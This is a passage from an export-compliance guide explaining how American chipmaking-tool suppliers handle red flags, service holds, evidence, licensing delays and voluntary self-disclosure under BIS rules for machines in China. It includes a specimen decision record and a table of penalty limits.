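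The most direct evidence is a wafer that does not match the process the factory says it runs, such as one with raised transistors in a factory that claims to make only flat ones. But it is normal for chipmakers to cover wafers and hide recipes, even from suppliers, to protect their processes, so an engineer who sees no wafers cannot conclude anything from that about what the factory makes.

### Reports of upgraded ASML machines

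The best-known reports of altered equipment concern lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto wafers. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese factories had upgraded older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines made by ASML. According to OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines*, the factories were making advanced chips for smartphones and AI.

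Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* describes how factories bought wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control subsystems on secondary markets. Some parts came from dismantled machines outside China and others from suppliers in legal grey areas. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated the parts without ASML's staff.

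The upgrades are meant to improve *overlay*, which is how accurately each new layer of a chip lines up with the layers beneath it. China can't buy machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, so its factories have to build their finest patterns from several DUV exposures, each of which adds another chance of misalignment. A steadier wafer stage reduces the error, so the factory discards fewer wafers.

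ASML may maintain machines already in China, but the Dutch government does not let it improve their positioning accuracy or speed by more than 1 percent, according to MEXC's *China bypasses chip export restrictions using retrofitted ASML equipment* (2025). For a machine that processes 275 wafers an hour, that limit would allow an increase of fewer than three wafers an hour. ASML said that it follows the law and does not support upgrades beyond the legal limits. Factories that want larger improvements therefore have a reason to hire someone else, and ASML may find those alterations at its next service visit.

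These accounts all derive from one newspaper report based on unnamed sources, so having several of them adds little evidence. They also differ about who was involved. MEXC names the chipmaker SMIC and Huawei as users of the parts, while Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025) treats it as unclear whether the two received the full set of upgrades. MEXC also says the analysis firm TechInsights had confirmed that SMIC was using modified machines to make chips beyond the 7-nanometre process. Examining a finished chip can show how fine its features are, but it gives much weaker evidence of which machine made the chip or whether anyone had altered that machine.

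Flag 23 covers requests to service a machine that the supplier knows somebody has upgraded. None of the accounts describes ASML receiving such a request, but they show that one is realistic, since a factory with a modified stage may still need ASML's help when the laser or cooling system fails.

A factory can also become more advanced without anyone altering its existing machines. The Star's *US companies to halt AI chip shipments to China* reported in April 2026 that the Commerce Department had ordered several toolmakers to halt certain shipments to two facilities of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. US officials believed the facilities might make China's most sophisticated chips. Tom's Hardware's *US stops exports of tools to China’s number two chip maker*, citing Reuters, says that a Hua Hong subsidiary was starting to build a 7-nanometre line at its Shanghai facility. The new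 line could change the licence requirements for spare parts for a supplier's older machines there, even if those machines have not been altered.

### What counts as altered

BIS describes the machine in flag 23 as one "altered after export, reexport, or transfer by a third-party". This most naturally means that a third party altered the machine, but grammatically it could also mean that a third party exported or transferred it and that anyone could have altered it afterwards.

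The ambiguity over "third party" matters when the customer's own engineers altered the machine. In contracts, a third party is usually someone other than the supplier and the customer, so the natural reading is that the flag doesn't cover a factory that rebuilds its own machine. That would be odd, because the factory's use of the machine is just as likely to be prohibited. A toolmaker would gain little from relying on this reading, because the list of flags is only illustrative and section 744.23 applies to advanced-node production regardless of who altered the machine.

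The natural reading of the wording excludes the toolmaker's own earlier upgrades, since the toolmaker is not a third party to its own service contract. It should know what it installed and whether the work needed a licence. The records may be less clear if it only sold a key that switched on a dormant feature. BIS notes that such features can take an item "from an uncontrolled to a controlled state", so a machine can change classification without new hardware.

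Replacing ordinary wear parts, such as seals, raises no red flag, even if another company made them, because it does not alter the equipment for a more advanced use. Larger parts are harder to judge. Tom's Hardware points out that distinguishing a like-for-like replacement from an upgrade is technically and legally hard, particularly when the original maker did not do the work. For example, a factory might replace a broken wafer stage with one from a newer model because nothing else was available, which would both repair and improve the machine.

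Flag 23 applies only if the machine has been altered for a more advanced *end use* that would normally need a licence. Comparing the machine's performance with its delivered specification helps, but isn't conclusive, because an improved machine may still make the same chips. If a contractor modifies a 90-nanometre machine for 45-nanometre production, the new use is more advanced, but the factory is still well short of the advanced-node threshold for logic chips, so flag 23 does not apply unless some other restriction does.

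Some machines could make advanced chips without any alteration. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was testing a Chinese-made 28-nanometre lithography machine for 7-nanometre-class chips by exposing one layer several times. TrendForce also notes that most Chinese buyers can lawfully purchase less advanced immersion DUV machines. Flag 23 requires an alteration, so it does not apply to a capable machine that nobody has changed. If capability alone raised the flag, toolmakers would have to investigate many ordinary factories. However, a supplier still needs a licence to send parts if it knows that a factory uses such a machine for advanced-node chips.

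### A 28-nanometre machine on a 14-nanometre line

In the example at the start of this section, assume that the machine deposits thin films on wafers and is subject to the EAR. This type of machine needs no licence for a Chinese factory making older chips. The factory is Chinese-owned and has never been on the Entity List. It has asked the toolmaker to fix an uneven film and update the control software. The technician finds the unfamiliar module, several settings outside the delivered range, and a job label that refers to a 14-nanometre product.

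These signs are enough to raise flag 23, but they are compatible with several different facts:

| What the toolmaker establishes | Result |
|---|---|
| The module is an equivalent replacement, the label is a mistake, and the building makes only 28-nanometre chips | Flag cleared |
| The machine now helps to package 14-nanometre chips from another factory, and the building makes no advanced-node chips | Flag cleared, if the packaging leaves the chips' technology level unchanged |
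| The machine still makes 28-nanometre chips, but the factory has opened a 14-nanometre line in the same building | Licence needed for parts and software |
| The factory moved the machine to 14-nanometre production in March 2022 | Licence needed for parts and software |
| The factory moved the machine to 14-nanometre production in 2024 without a licence | Service ends |
| The factory will not say what the machine makes | Flag unresolved, so no service |

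If the flag is cleared, the toolmaker still has to classify each part and the software, as it would for any repair. For the packaging work, it would want to check where the finished wafers come from. If it can't tell whether the packaging changes the chips' technology level, it can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

If the machine still does its original work but stands next to a 14-nanometre production line, its end use has not obviously changed, so there is no obvious violation. The toolmaker can apply for a licence to send the items needed for the repair. BIS will normally refuse because the factory is Chinese-owned, but it may review the application case by case if an uncontrolled equivalent is available.

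The March 2022 move did not break BIS's end-use rule for advanced-node factories, because BIS only introduced that rule in October of that year. The machine is therefore not tainted, but today's parts still need a licence. The toolmaker should check that the evidence for the date is good, because a move seven months later could have been a violation.

A factory might also admit to 14-nanometre work but describe it as a trial. That description could matter because section 744.23 refers to facilities where *production* of advanced-node chips occurs, and the EAR treat prototypes and pilot production schemes as development. A factory that has made only a few test wafers may therefore be outside the rule for now, but one that sells chips from its "pilot line" would have difficulty arguing this. Even a genuine trial suggests that the factory intends to make advanced-node chips later, which raises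 flag 18.

If the factory moved the machine in 2024 without a licence, General Prohibition Ten bars the entire repair. Removing the unfamiliar module or returning the machine to 28-nanometre production would not undo the violation, which was the unlicensed change of use.

The result could differ for a Japanese machine that is not subject to the EAR. General Prohibition Ten would not apply, so American law would not bar the Japanese toolmaker's technicians, including any Americans, from working on it because of the 2024 move alone. They would still have to comply with Japanese law, and any American-made part they installed would need a BIS licence.

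## How to pause, inquire and decide

When a service desk finds the wrong serial number or a technician finds an unfamiliar module, the supplier has to decide what to stop, whom to ask and what would count as an answer. BIS gives six pieces of advice in its "Know Your Customer" guidance:

1. Decide whether there are red flags.
2. If there are, inquire.
3. Do not self-blind.
4. Make sure employees know how to handle red flags.
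5. Reevaluate all the information after the inquiry.
6. Refrain from the transaction, or advise BIS and wait.

The advice on self-blinding and employees applies all the time. For a particular request, the supplier has to identify the flag, inquire, reevaluate and decide. BIS doesn't mention a formal hold, but a supplier needs one, or the parts department may ship a pump while the compliance department is still asking questions. The EAR leave the design of the hold to each company.

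### Placing the hold

The scope of the hold should depend on the flag. If the doubt is about a machine's licence history (flag 22) or alterations to it (flag 23), the supplier should stop all work on that machine, whoever asks for it. Flags 20 and 27 concern what a factory makes, so the hold should cover everything going to that building. If a new customer seems to be standing in for a party on the Entity List (flags 24 and 25), the supplier should stop all business with that customer. The supplier may also have to widen a hold. For example, a technician who finds a 14-nanometre job label on an altered machine has a reason to question the spare parts for the machine beside it.

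A hold on a machine should cover technician visits, spare parts, software updates, remote fixes, telephone advice, training, price negotiations, goods waiting at a freight forwarder, and modules due to return from the repair depot. The supplier should enter the machine's serial number in the key server on the first day to stop software keys from renewing automatically. It should leave any incoming feed of diagnostic data switched on, because cutting off information it would normally receive would be self-blinding.

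Stopping work suddenly can be dangerous because some chipmaking machines use toxic or flammable gases. A supplier that only suspects a violation is pausing as its own precaution, so it can let the technician make the machine safe before leaving. If the supplier already knows of a violation, even that safety work may violate General Prohibition Ten, which has no written exception for it. Technicians should therefore check the serial numbers before they open any equipment.

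Any employee should be able to place a hold, but very few people should have the authority to lift it. BIS's guidance mentions senior officials but doesn't specify a post. The natural choice is a senior compliance officer whose pay doesn't depend on sales. That officer will often need an engineer's opinion, because few lawyers can tell a replacement wafer stage from an upgraded one. A sales director who disagrees can appeal to the general counsel, but should not be able to release the parts in the meantime.

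Field engineers and sales staff should report what they see directly to the compliance department, preferably the same day, rather than through an account manager who stands to lose the order. A useful report includes serial numbers, dates, the customer's own words, and photographs if the factory allows them. "The plate on chamber B doesn't match our build record" is better than "this machine looks smuggled", because it records a fact without committing the company to an unchecked conclusion. Ford, a trade consultant, recommends training engineering, sales and customer service staff in export rules, and setting up an escalation process before anything goes wrong. Someone should also tell engineers what came of their reports, or they will stop sending them.

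### When the customer's word is enough

Most requests never reach this stage. If there is no red flag and no express requirement to check, the supplier can repeat the customer's statements in its own export documents.

When a red flag puts facts in doubt, the supplier can no longer rely on the customer's word for them. It can still use the customer's explanation, but must check it. For example, if the doubt is about how a machine reached China, the supplier has to verify the machine's route and date of arrival, but does not also have to audit the factory's accounts.

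The EAR do not define how thorough the inquiry must be. BIS came closest in its 2004 proposed rule, *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor*, which called for an inquiry "reasonable for a party in your circumstances". BIS would have expected a more thorough inquiry from a manufacturer selling specially ordered equipment in an industry it knew well than from a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. The proposal never became law, but a toolmaker that builds, installs and services its own machines should assume that BIS still expects more of it than of a parts dealer.

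BIS encourages suppliers to do background research on new customers and to screen names against the government's Consolidated Screening List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*. When a customer requests service, asking "Did the machine arrive before December 31, 2024?" reveals the answer the supplier needs, so it is better to ask "When did it arrive, and who moved it?" The supplier can tell the customer that the request is under export review without explaining what raised the suspicion.

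### Grading the evidence

BIS doesn't publish a ranking of evidence. A reasonable one depends on who produced the evidence and how hard it would be to fake. From strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government confirmation, such as a licence or advisory opinion | What BIS authorised, or how it interprets a rule | Covers only the facts that BIS received |
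| Machine logs that the supplier reads itself | When the machine ran, and often with which settings | Someone may have reset the clock or wiped the memory |
| Site visit by the supplier's staff | What is installed and running now | Covers one day, and only the rooms the factory opens |
| Shipping and installation records | Where the machine went, and when | The supplier's own records often end with the first buyer, and a broker can forge later ones |
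| Corporate registries | Who formally owns the customer, and since when | Reveal nothing about how the customer uses the machine |
| Signed end-use certificate | Which named person vouches for the use | Is still the customer's word |
| Unsigned customer statement | What the supplier should check | Costs nothing to invent |

The ranking of evidence depends on the question. A registry extract is better evidence of who owns a factory than any machine log. An invoice, a packing list and a letter that all come from the same broker should count as one piece of evidence, because a broker willing to forge one could forge all three.

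Signed certificates have some value, since a false one gives the supplier grounds to end the contract and gives investigators a name. But they do little to separate honest customers from dishonest ones. Suppose a supplier thinks a machine is equally likely to have arrived lawfully or unlawfully. If 99 percent of honest customers would sign a certificate, and so would 95 percent of dishonest ones, then after a signature the chance of a lawful arrival is:

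0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51 percent

Now suppose the supplier asks for a shipping record directly from the carrier, and that 80 percent of honest customers could arrange this but only 10 percent of dishonest ones:

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 89 percent

The percentages are invented. The point is that the best evidence is whatever a dishonest customer would find hardest to supply.

Government confirmation is strong evidence, but a supplier can't count on an official visiting its customer before shipment. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 records 54 pre-licence checks, in which officials examine a foreign party before shipment. BIS handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025. It carried out another 1,786 checks after shipment, too late to help a supplier that is still deciding.

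### Four ways to end a hold

Once the answers are in, the supplier has to go back over everything it knows, including facts that seemed unimportant before the inquiry. It then has four possible exits:

| Exit | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Documented explanation | The evidence explains the flag | The supplier bears the risk of being wrong |
| Licence application | The supplier can state the facts, and the job needs or may need a licence | BIS may take months and then refuse |
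| Advisory opinion | The facts are clear but the rule is not, or flag 27 applies | It does not authorise an export |
| Refusal | Doubt remains and BIS is unlikely to resolve it | The supplier loses the business |

The supplier can restart work immediately only if it has a documented explanation for each suspicious fact, and parts and software may still need their own licences. If a factory explains an unfamiliar module but not a 14-nanometre label, the supplier should keep the hold in place.

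Under BIS's *Part 748*, a licence applicant must disclose all the parties to the transaction. If it isn't sure who counts as a party, it should name everyone involved and explain their roles. A licence obtained without disclosing the required facts is void. Only a person in the United States may apply for a licence to export from there, but a foreign company can apply for one to reexport.

The customer's identity may decide whether a supplier gets a licence. BIS reports that from April to December 2025 it granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List, all for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries. It is likely to refuse an application for a routine repair at a listed factory.

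An advisory opinion is BIS's written view of how the rules apply. The request must include all available information on the parties and the proposed use, along with model numbers, technical literature and any known ECCNs. BIS can advise whether a transaction needs a licence and whether it would probably grant one, but the reply doesn't commit BIS to granting it. The EAR give BIS 30 days to reply. If the only question is a part's ECCN, the supplier can instead file a classification request, which has a 14-day period. Neither request can establish facts about a transaction, such as when a broker moved a machine.

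A supplier can clear flag 27, on physically connected factories, only with an advisory opinion confirming that the relevant facility's production node is not advanced. Either the exporter or the factory may have obtained the opinion, so the supplier should ask its customer for a copy before requesting one itself. Without the opinion, the supplier can still apply for a licence on the basis that the two buildings are one advanced facility.

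Toolmakers do not need permission from BIS to refuse work, but refusing may breach a service contract. They can reduce this risk by including in the contract a right to suspend work during an export review.

### When a supplier must report to BIS

Unlike the general guidance, Licence Exception HBM, which permits suppliers to send some high-bandwidth memory for packaging, sets a deadline for reporting an unresolved flag. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires only written confirmation from a packaging site whose owner is headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries and has no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The site must confirm that it packaged the memory and sent it to the named designer. Any other site must send the finished products back to the supplier, who counts the memory units inside.

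The 1 percent limit on discrepancies applies to this count. If a supplier sends 10,000 units and gets back products containing 9,880, the gap is 1.2 percent, which exceeds the limit. Breakage during packaging might explain it, in which case the site should have scrap records. If the supplier can't resolve the discrepancy, it must send BIS a report within 60 days that gives the quantities, dates, parties and end use, and explains what the supplier has done or plans to do about the flag. The hold continues after the supplier files the report.

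For other flags, the supplier has to choose how to "advise BIS". The guidance calls for a licence application or another form that BIS specifies. BIS staff will discuss a possible red flag by telephone, but BIS gives formal decisions only on complete written submissions. BIS also has a confidential form for tips, but it does not reply to them, so a supplier that needs an answer will not get one that way.

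### What to keep, and for how long

A company must usually keep export records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any known reexport or diversion, and the end of the transaction. Shipping a new part in 2026 therefore starts a new period for that shipment's records. If BIS asks for a record, the company must not destroy it without permission, even after five years. The supplier must also keep the packaging site's confirmation and its own count under Licence Exception HBM, and show them to BIS on request.

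A supplier should keep a dated record of its decision and what it knew at the time, along with the documents it relied on. BIS may examine the case years later, when the outcome makes the warning signs look obvious, and this record is the supplier's best protection against hindsight. It should include evidence against the decision, because a file of only reassuring documents looks as if someone assembled it afterwards.

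### How long BIS takes to answer

BIS has 90 calendar days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out the timetable. BIS has nine days for its first review. It may then refer the application to other agencies, which have 30 days to make a recommendation, and disagreements go to interagency committees. Days spent waiting for more information from the applicant do not count toward the deadline, so an incomplete application delays the decision. If BIS misses the deadline, the applicant still has no licence.

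BIS says it took an average of 62 days to process license applications in 2025 and describes its licensing as expeditious. Exporters reported much longer times to CSIS, which received answers from 31 companies between January and March 2026, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. Of those that reported review times, 56 percent gave an average above 180 days, and only 22 percent gave one within the 90-day limit. The median was 210 days for firms with China as a primary market and 135 days for the others. Several firms said that applications for China seemed to sit at the final stage until BIS's leadership settled its policy.

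A July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, also with 31 respondents, had similar results. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 31 percent had licences pending for one to two years.

Trade groups distributed or ran both surveys, and companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond. The survey figures are still compatible with BIS's average, because that average covers all kinds of goods and destinations and counts only completed applications. If BIS completes 99 applications in 60 days each and leaves another pending for two years, its average is still 60 days. A toolmaker planning a repair in China should give more weight to the survey figures.

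It is less clear when the slowdown began. A July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blamed BIS's current leadership, noting that the average had risen from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025 and that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff. But BIS puts the 2024 average at 60 days, so nearly all of that increase came before the present administration. The very long waits may be newer, since 56 percent of respondents to the Business Council's survey said that comparable applications used to take one to three months.

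### More enforcement, less contact

*Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), a CSIS analysis published in November, describes BIS as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. It proposes four steps to keep the resulting compliance burden manageable. The earlier CSIS survey paper recommended monitoring whether BIS meets its deadlines, hiring more licensing officers with semiconductor expertise, telling applicants when a policy hold is delaying their applications, and reviving regular meetings with industry.

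Suppliers now have fewer ways to get informal guidance. Zheng reports that BIS has cut most meetings of its technical advisory committees since 2025 and postponed its annual conference for exporters. In that survey, 57 percent of respondents complained of unreliable communication from licensing officers. Only 8 percent of CSIS's respondents called BIS very responsive, and some firms had hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. Smaller firms are less able to afford such lawyers, but neither survey can measure the difference, and CSIS's respondents were nearly all large companies.

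BIS presents the same period as a success. It reports "a major ramp-up in enforcement" and says it has ended the previous administration's "rubber-stamping" of applications, so some of what exporters call delay may be deliberate caution. It also reports answering 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, an increase of 4,755. This suggests BIS has not stopped talking to exporters, though the increase could also mean more applicants are asking what happened to their licences.

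BIS's 2027 budget request emphasizes enforcement. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that BIS asked for $450 million, a 91.5 percent increase, and finds nothing in its statement about expanding licensing, outreach or guidance. According to Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI*, the plan includes 370 more enforcement agents. They would make it riskier to ignore a red flag without making it easier to resolve one. A bipartisan bill described in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* would direct BIS to decide license applications within 90 days and would order an audit of its review process.

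### What waiting is worth

A supplier can stay out of trouble either by advising BIS and waiting or by refusing the job. Waiting keeps approval possible, but how useful that is depends on the customer and the kind of doubt. A Korean-owned factory in China that needs a spare part requiring a license could realistically get approval, so applying makes sense even if it takes seven months. If the missing fact is when a broker moved a machine, BIS probably doesn't know it either, so waiting is less likely to help.

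For the customer, a long wait may be no better than a refusal. A factory with a broken machine can't leave it idle for 210 days, and will probably look for another supplier or an independent repairer. In the Business Council's survey, 82 percent of companies said their pending licences covered items with comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers. The companies have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, the pause often means that another supplier does the work.

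Slow answers also give compliance staff a reason to avoid asking BIS. If an answer takes seven months, staff will be tempted to accept a weak explanation. Woolley, writing for the research firm Kharon, describes how the supplier Coastal, worried about delay, did not wait for a BIS licence for its large sales to SMIC. Coastal was among the companies penalised in 2026. A supplier can resist this pressure by setting a date on which it will refuse the job if BIS has not replied, and it should never set a date for going ahead without a reply.

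In 2004, BIS proposed letting suppliers report a red flag and explain how they had resolved it. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. If BIS agreed with the resolution, and the supplier had reported honestly and had no other knowledge of a violation, the supplier would have been safe from enforcement over that flag. BIS (2006) withdrew the proposal, citing public comments and its own review of the existing rules. A supplier that resolves a flag today therefore has to rely on its own judgement, even if it sends BIS the whole file.

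### A specimen decision record

The following record is for an invented American toolmaker. The machine is the same type as the etching machine from Korea, and we again assume that a factory making only older chips needed no licence for it until December 31, 2024.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Request | November 16, 2026. A factory in Hefei, China, asks for a new vacuum pump and a software key for an etching machine with two chambers. |
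| Flag | Flag 22. Our build record places the machine in Taiwan, where we installed it in 2018. |
| Hold | From November 16, on all parts, keys, visits and advice for this machine. Key server blocked the same day. |
| Questions | When did the platform and each chamber arrive? Who moved them? Who has used them since? What does the factory make? |
| Customer's answers | A broker delivered the machine in October 2024. The factory makes only 40-nanometre logic chips. |
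| Evidence | The carrier confirms that the platform and chamber A reached Shanghai on October 14, 2024, and the Taiwanese export papers cover both. Logs show them running in Hefei from November. Chamber B belongs to a machine we sold to Singapore, and its Hefei log begins in March 2025. Our site visit and the factory's product list support the 40-nanometre claim. The factory has never been on the Entity List. |
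| Remaining doubt | Chamber B may have entered China after the control began. The customer now says the broker supplied it "later", and has no papers. |
| Exits considered | A documented explanation covers the platform and chamber A only. A licence for the pump and key would not show how chamber B arrived. An advisory opinion would not help, because the rule is clear and the missing date is a fact. |
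| Decision | December 4, 2026. No service. The hold stays until January 15, 2027, and we will then refuse the job unless the customer produces a shipping record from before the control, or a licence, for chamber B. |
| Reasons | We specially designed chamber B for this model, so it has needed a licence for China since December 31, 2024. BIS might have granted one to a factory making older chips, so the customer may yet find it. The pump and key serve both chambers, so we cannot repair only the part we have cleared. |
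| Decided by | Senior compliance officer, on an etching engineer's advice. The sales director objected to the delay. |
| Follow-up | If the customer clears chamber B, check the pump's ECCN and apply for a licence for the key if it needs one. Our service desk gave telephone advice on chamber B in June 2026. Counsel to review. |

The toolmaker should not give the factory instructions for removing chamber B while the question is open, because General Prohibition Ten also covers removal and storage. This applies even if the sales director proposes that the factory remove the chamber so that the toolmaker can repair the rest.

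## What to do when a violation has already happened

At the end of the specimen record, the toolmaker still didn't know when chamber B had reached Hefei. Suppose the customer finds the carrier's record on January 12, 2027, which shows that a broker moved the chamber from Singapore in February 2025, after the control took effect. The broker admits it had no authorisation. The toolmaker now knows of a violation connected with the chamber, so General Prohibition Ten bars it from servicing the chamber.

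The toolmaker still may not send the technician, even though it was innocent in 2025. A paid service contract doesn't change this, because two companies can't agree to set the EAR aside. By refusing, the toolmaker may owe a refund or face a claim in a Chinese court that doesn't accept American law as an excuse.

The factory may not knowingly keep using the chamber, and a data centre that learns a dealer smuggled its AI servers may not keep using them either.

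### Whose violation it is

Before it writes to BIS, the toolmaker should review its own past conduct, because a voluntary self-disclosure is a report by a party that believes it may itself have violated the EAR. If only the broker violated the EAR, the toolmaker has nothing to self-disclose, but it can still notify BIS of the broker's violation.

The service desk's telephone advice in June 2026 probably didn't breach General Prohibition Ten, because nobody had noticed the serial number yet. But suppose the toolmaker's lawyers find that the desk also shipped a $40,000 chuck for the chamber that month without the required licence. That shipment was a violation regardless of what the toolmaker knew, so the toolmaker now has its own violation to consider disclosing.

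### The two routes for disclosure

Companies disclose to the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE), the branch of BIS that investigates violations. Section 764.5 of the EAR, in BIS's *Part 764*, provides one route for significant violations and a lighter one for minor or technical violations:

| | Significant | Minor or technical |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A short notice, as soon as possible after discovery | An abbreviated report, which can cover all such violations from the preceding quarter |
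| Next step | A full account within 180 days | None, unless OEE asks for a full account |
| Result | An investigation, which can end in anything from no action to a criminal referral | No action or a warning letter, generally within 60 days |

The lighter procedure is meant for mistakes such as losing records in a flood, or citing the wrong licence exception when another would have covered the shipment. The test is whether the violation involves an aggravating factor. BIS drafted it awkwardly, because section 764.5 refers to "section III(A)" of the penalty guidelines, where paragraph A deals only with wilful or reckless conduct. A literal reading would let a company use the lighter procedure for a very sensitive part as long as it had not acted wilfully or recklessly. BIS explained the rule as covering aggravating factors generally, and it tells anyone who is unsure to follow the fuller procedure,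 as a toolmaker that sent a chuck to China without the required licence should.

The first notice only has to name a contact person and describe the general nature and extent of the suspected violations. If the goods are still on their way and someone could stop them, the company should telephone OEE and confirm in writing later.

Speed matters because a disclosure earns credit only if OEE receives it before any US agency has learned much the same information from another source and begun an inquiry. An early notice can also cover violations the company finds later. If the company includes them in a full account that arrives on time, OEE treats them as disclosed on the date it received the first notice.

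In its full account, the company explains what happened, when and how, identifies everyone involved, and gives the licence numbers and the value and ECCN of each item. It attaches supporting documents and certifies that its statements are true. OEE recommends reviewing the five years before the first notice, and the company gets no credit for any violation it leaves out.

A company that needs longer than 180 days must request an extension before the deadline and show that it started promptly. In return, OEE may require the company to agree to pause the statute of limitations. Missing the deadline can reduce or eliminate the credit, but it isn't a further violation.

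A disclosure also needs senior management's full knowledge and authorisation, so an engineer who emails BIS without it has not disclosed on the firm's behalf. If that email leads OEE to open an inquiry, the firm's own disclosure will come too late.

### How disclosure affects the penalty

Until BIS last rewrote these rules in September 2024, a company that kept quiet about a violation only gave up the credit for disclosing it. Under BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant apparent violation is now an aggravating factor, which can increase the penalty. The factor applies only to violations that the firm itself committed and uncovered, so a toolmaker doesn't face a higher penalty under it for failing to report the broker.

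BIS also removed the caps on base penalties, the starting figures that OEE then adjusts up or down. Under the old guidelines, the base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious violation involving a $100 million transaction could not exceed $125,000. It can now reach half the transaction's value, or $50 million.

The base penalty depends on whether the company disclosed and on whether OEE's director considers the case egregious. With the maximum penalties in force in August 2026, the upper limits would be:

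| Violation | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 chuck, not egregious | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $40,000 chuck, egregious | $187,237 | $374,474 |
| $3 million repair contract, not egregious | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $3 million repair contract, egregious | $3 million | $6 million |

Disclosure halves the limit in every row. For the chuck, a finding that the case is egregious changes the limit far more, multiplying it by more than nine.

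OEE normally takes the transaction value from invoices. If it can't establish a value that way, it may use the market value of the items or the economic benefit to the company. A free warranty repair has no price on its invoice, so OEE might use the value of the machine, which could be a hundred times the value of the work.

Many cases end before a penalty is calculated. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* explains that OEE often resolves isolated, good-faith mistakes with a no-action letter or a warning. In 2024 BIS also formally added a non-monetary settlement for cases that fall between a warning and a fine. In such a settlement, the company accepts a suspended denial order with conditions such as staff training.

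BIS doesn't appear to have changed its disclosure rules since then. The guidelines still listed non-disclosure as an aggravating factor in August 2026, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 did not change them. The Justice Department has made the larger change.

### Asking permission to deal with the item

Filing a disclosure doesn't allow a supplier to resume service. BIS reasons that anyone who has filed one knows that a violation "may have occurred", and so needs permission for anything that section 764.2(e) would forbid. This standard is easier to meet than awareness of a high probability of a violation. A supplier that discloses on thin evidence could therefore be barred from servicing a machine it might otherwise have cleared, so it should consider asking for permission the day it discloses.

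Until 2024, this procedure was open only to parties that had made a voluntary self-disclosure, which excluded an innocent toolmaker with nothing to disclose. Now any person, including the factory, a leasing company or a bank, may notify OEE's director of a violation and request permission.

The applicant sends a signed request on letterhead to BIS's Office of Exporter Services, with a copy to OEE. It must include:

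- when and how the violation occurred, and any licence numbers;
- the item's description, quantity, value and classification;
- the names and addresses of everyone the request covers;
- the activities the applicant wants to carry out, and the end use;
- a contact person, and a copy of the disclosure or notice.

The toolmaker should list the activities carefully because BIS decides on what the applicant describes. A request to "repair chamber B" might not cover storing its parts at a depot or negotiating next year's contract. The request should also name the factory, the freight forwarder and any bank involved, since it is unclear whether they could rely on a permission that doesn't mention them.

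While the request is pending, the prohibition still applies, so the hold stays in place. Section 764.5 sets no deadline for BIS and doesn't treat silence as consent. BIS promised in January 2024 to expedite these requests, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Wants More Self-Disclosures of Export Violations*, but a toolmaker would be unwise to give its customer a firm date.

The section also doesn't set out how BIS will decide. BIS was more generous with goods shipped unlawfully to Libya during the embargo. It let companies that had not been party to the original shipment service less sensitive goods without a licence if, within 90 days of starting, they reported how the goods had arrived. It also promised to look favourably on civil uses of the rest. No such scheme exists for chipmaking machines in China, and BIS is unlikely to help a factory run a machine whose export it would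 have refused.

If BIS grants permission, future activities within its scope do not violate section 764.2(e). The permission doesn't excuse the original violation or replace any licence that a new part or service needs. For a machine that someone brought into China unlawfully, the requirements would be:

| What the supplier wants to do | Permission or notice for the machine | Separate licence |
|---|---|---|
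| Fit an ordinary screw | Permission | Usually none if the factory makes only older chips and isn't on the Entity List |
| Fit a specially designed chuck | Permission | Yes, if the chuck's ECCN requires one |
| Renew a software key | Permission | Yes, if the software or hardware it unlocks requires one |
| Move the machine to another country, or to a new user in China | Permission, including for any use of a licence exception | Yes, if that movement requires one |
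| Return the machine to the United States | Notice to OEE only | No BIS licence, although Chinese law may restrict the export |

A licence application for moving the machine must mention the disclosure or notice, if the applicant knows of it, and include a copy.

### Returning an item to the United States

Before 2024, a company had to ask BIS for permission before bringing back an unlawfully exported item. Now it only has to notify OEE's director. Once the item is back, the company may repair, resell or re-export it without further permission under section 764.5, as long as it follows the ordinary rules.

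The wording refers to an item that someone has "unlawfully exported", which doesn't clearly fit chamber B. The chamber left the United States lawfully, and the violation occurred only when the broker took it from Singapore to China. BIS probably meant to cover such items, because returning them serves the same purpose. The toolmaker should still describe the route in its notice and ask OEE to confirm that the wording covers chamber B before removing it.

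It should also ask about payment. The factory may refuse to return an expensive chamber without payment, and section 764.2(e) forbids buying an item connected with a violation. A purchase made solely to return the chamber is arguably part of the return, but section 764.5 doesn't specifically address it.

### Whether to disclose

Disclosure to BIS is usually voluntary, but a company may have to correct something it told BIS earlier. If the toolmaker stated in a licence application that chamber B would stay in Singapore, section 764.2(g) may require it to tell BIS immediately in writing that the chamber has moved.

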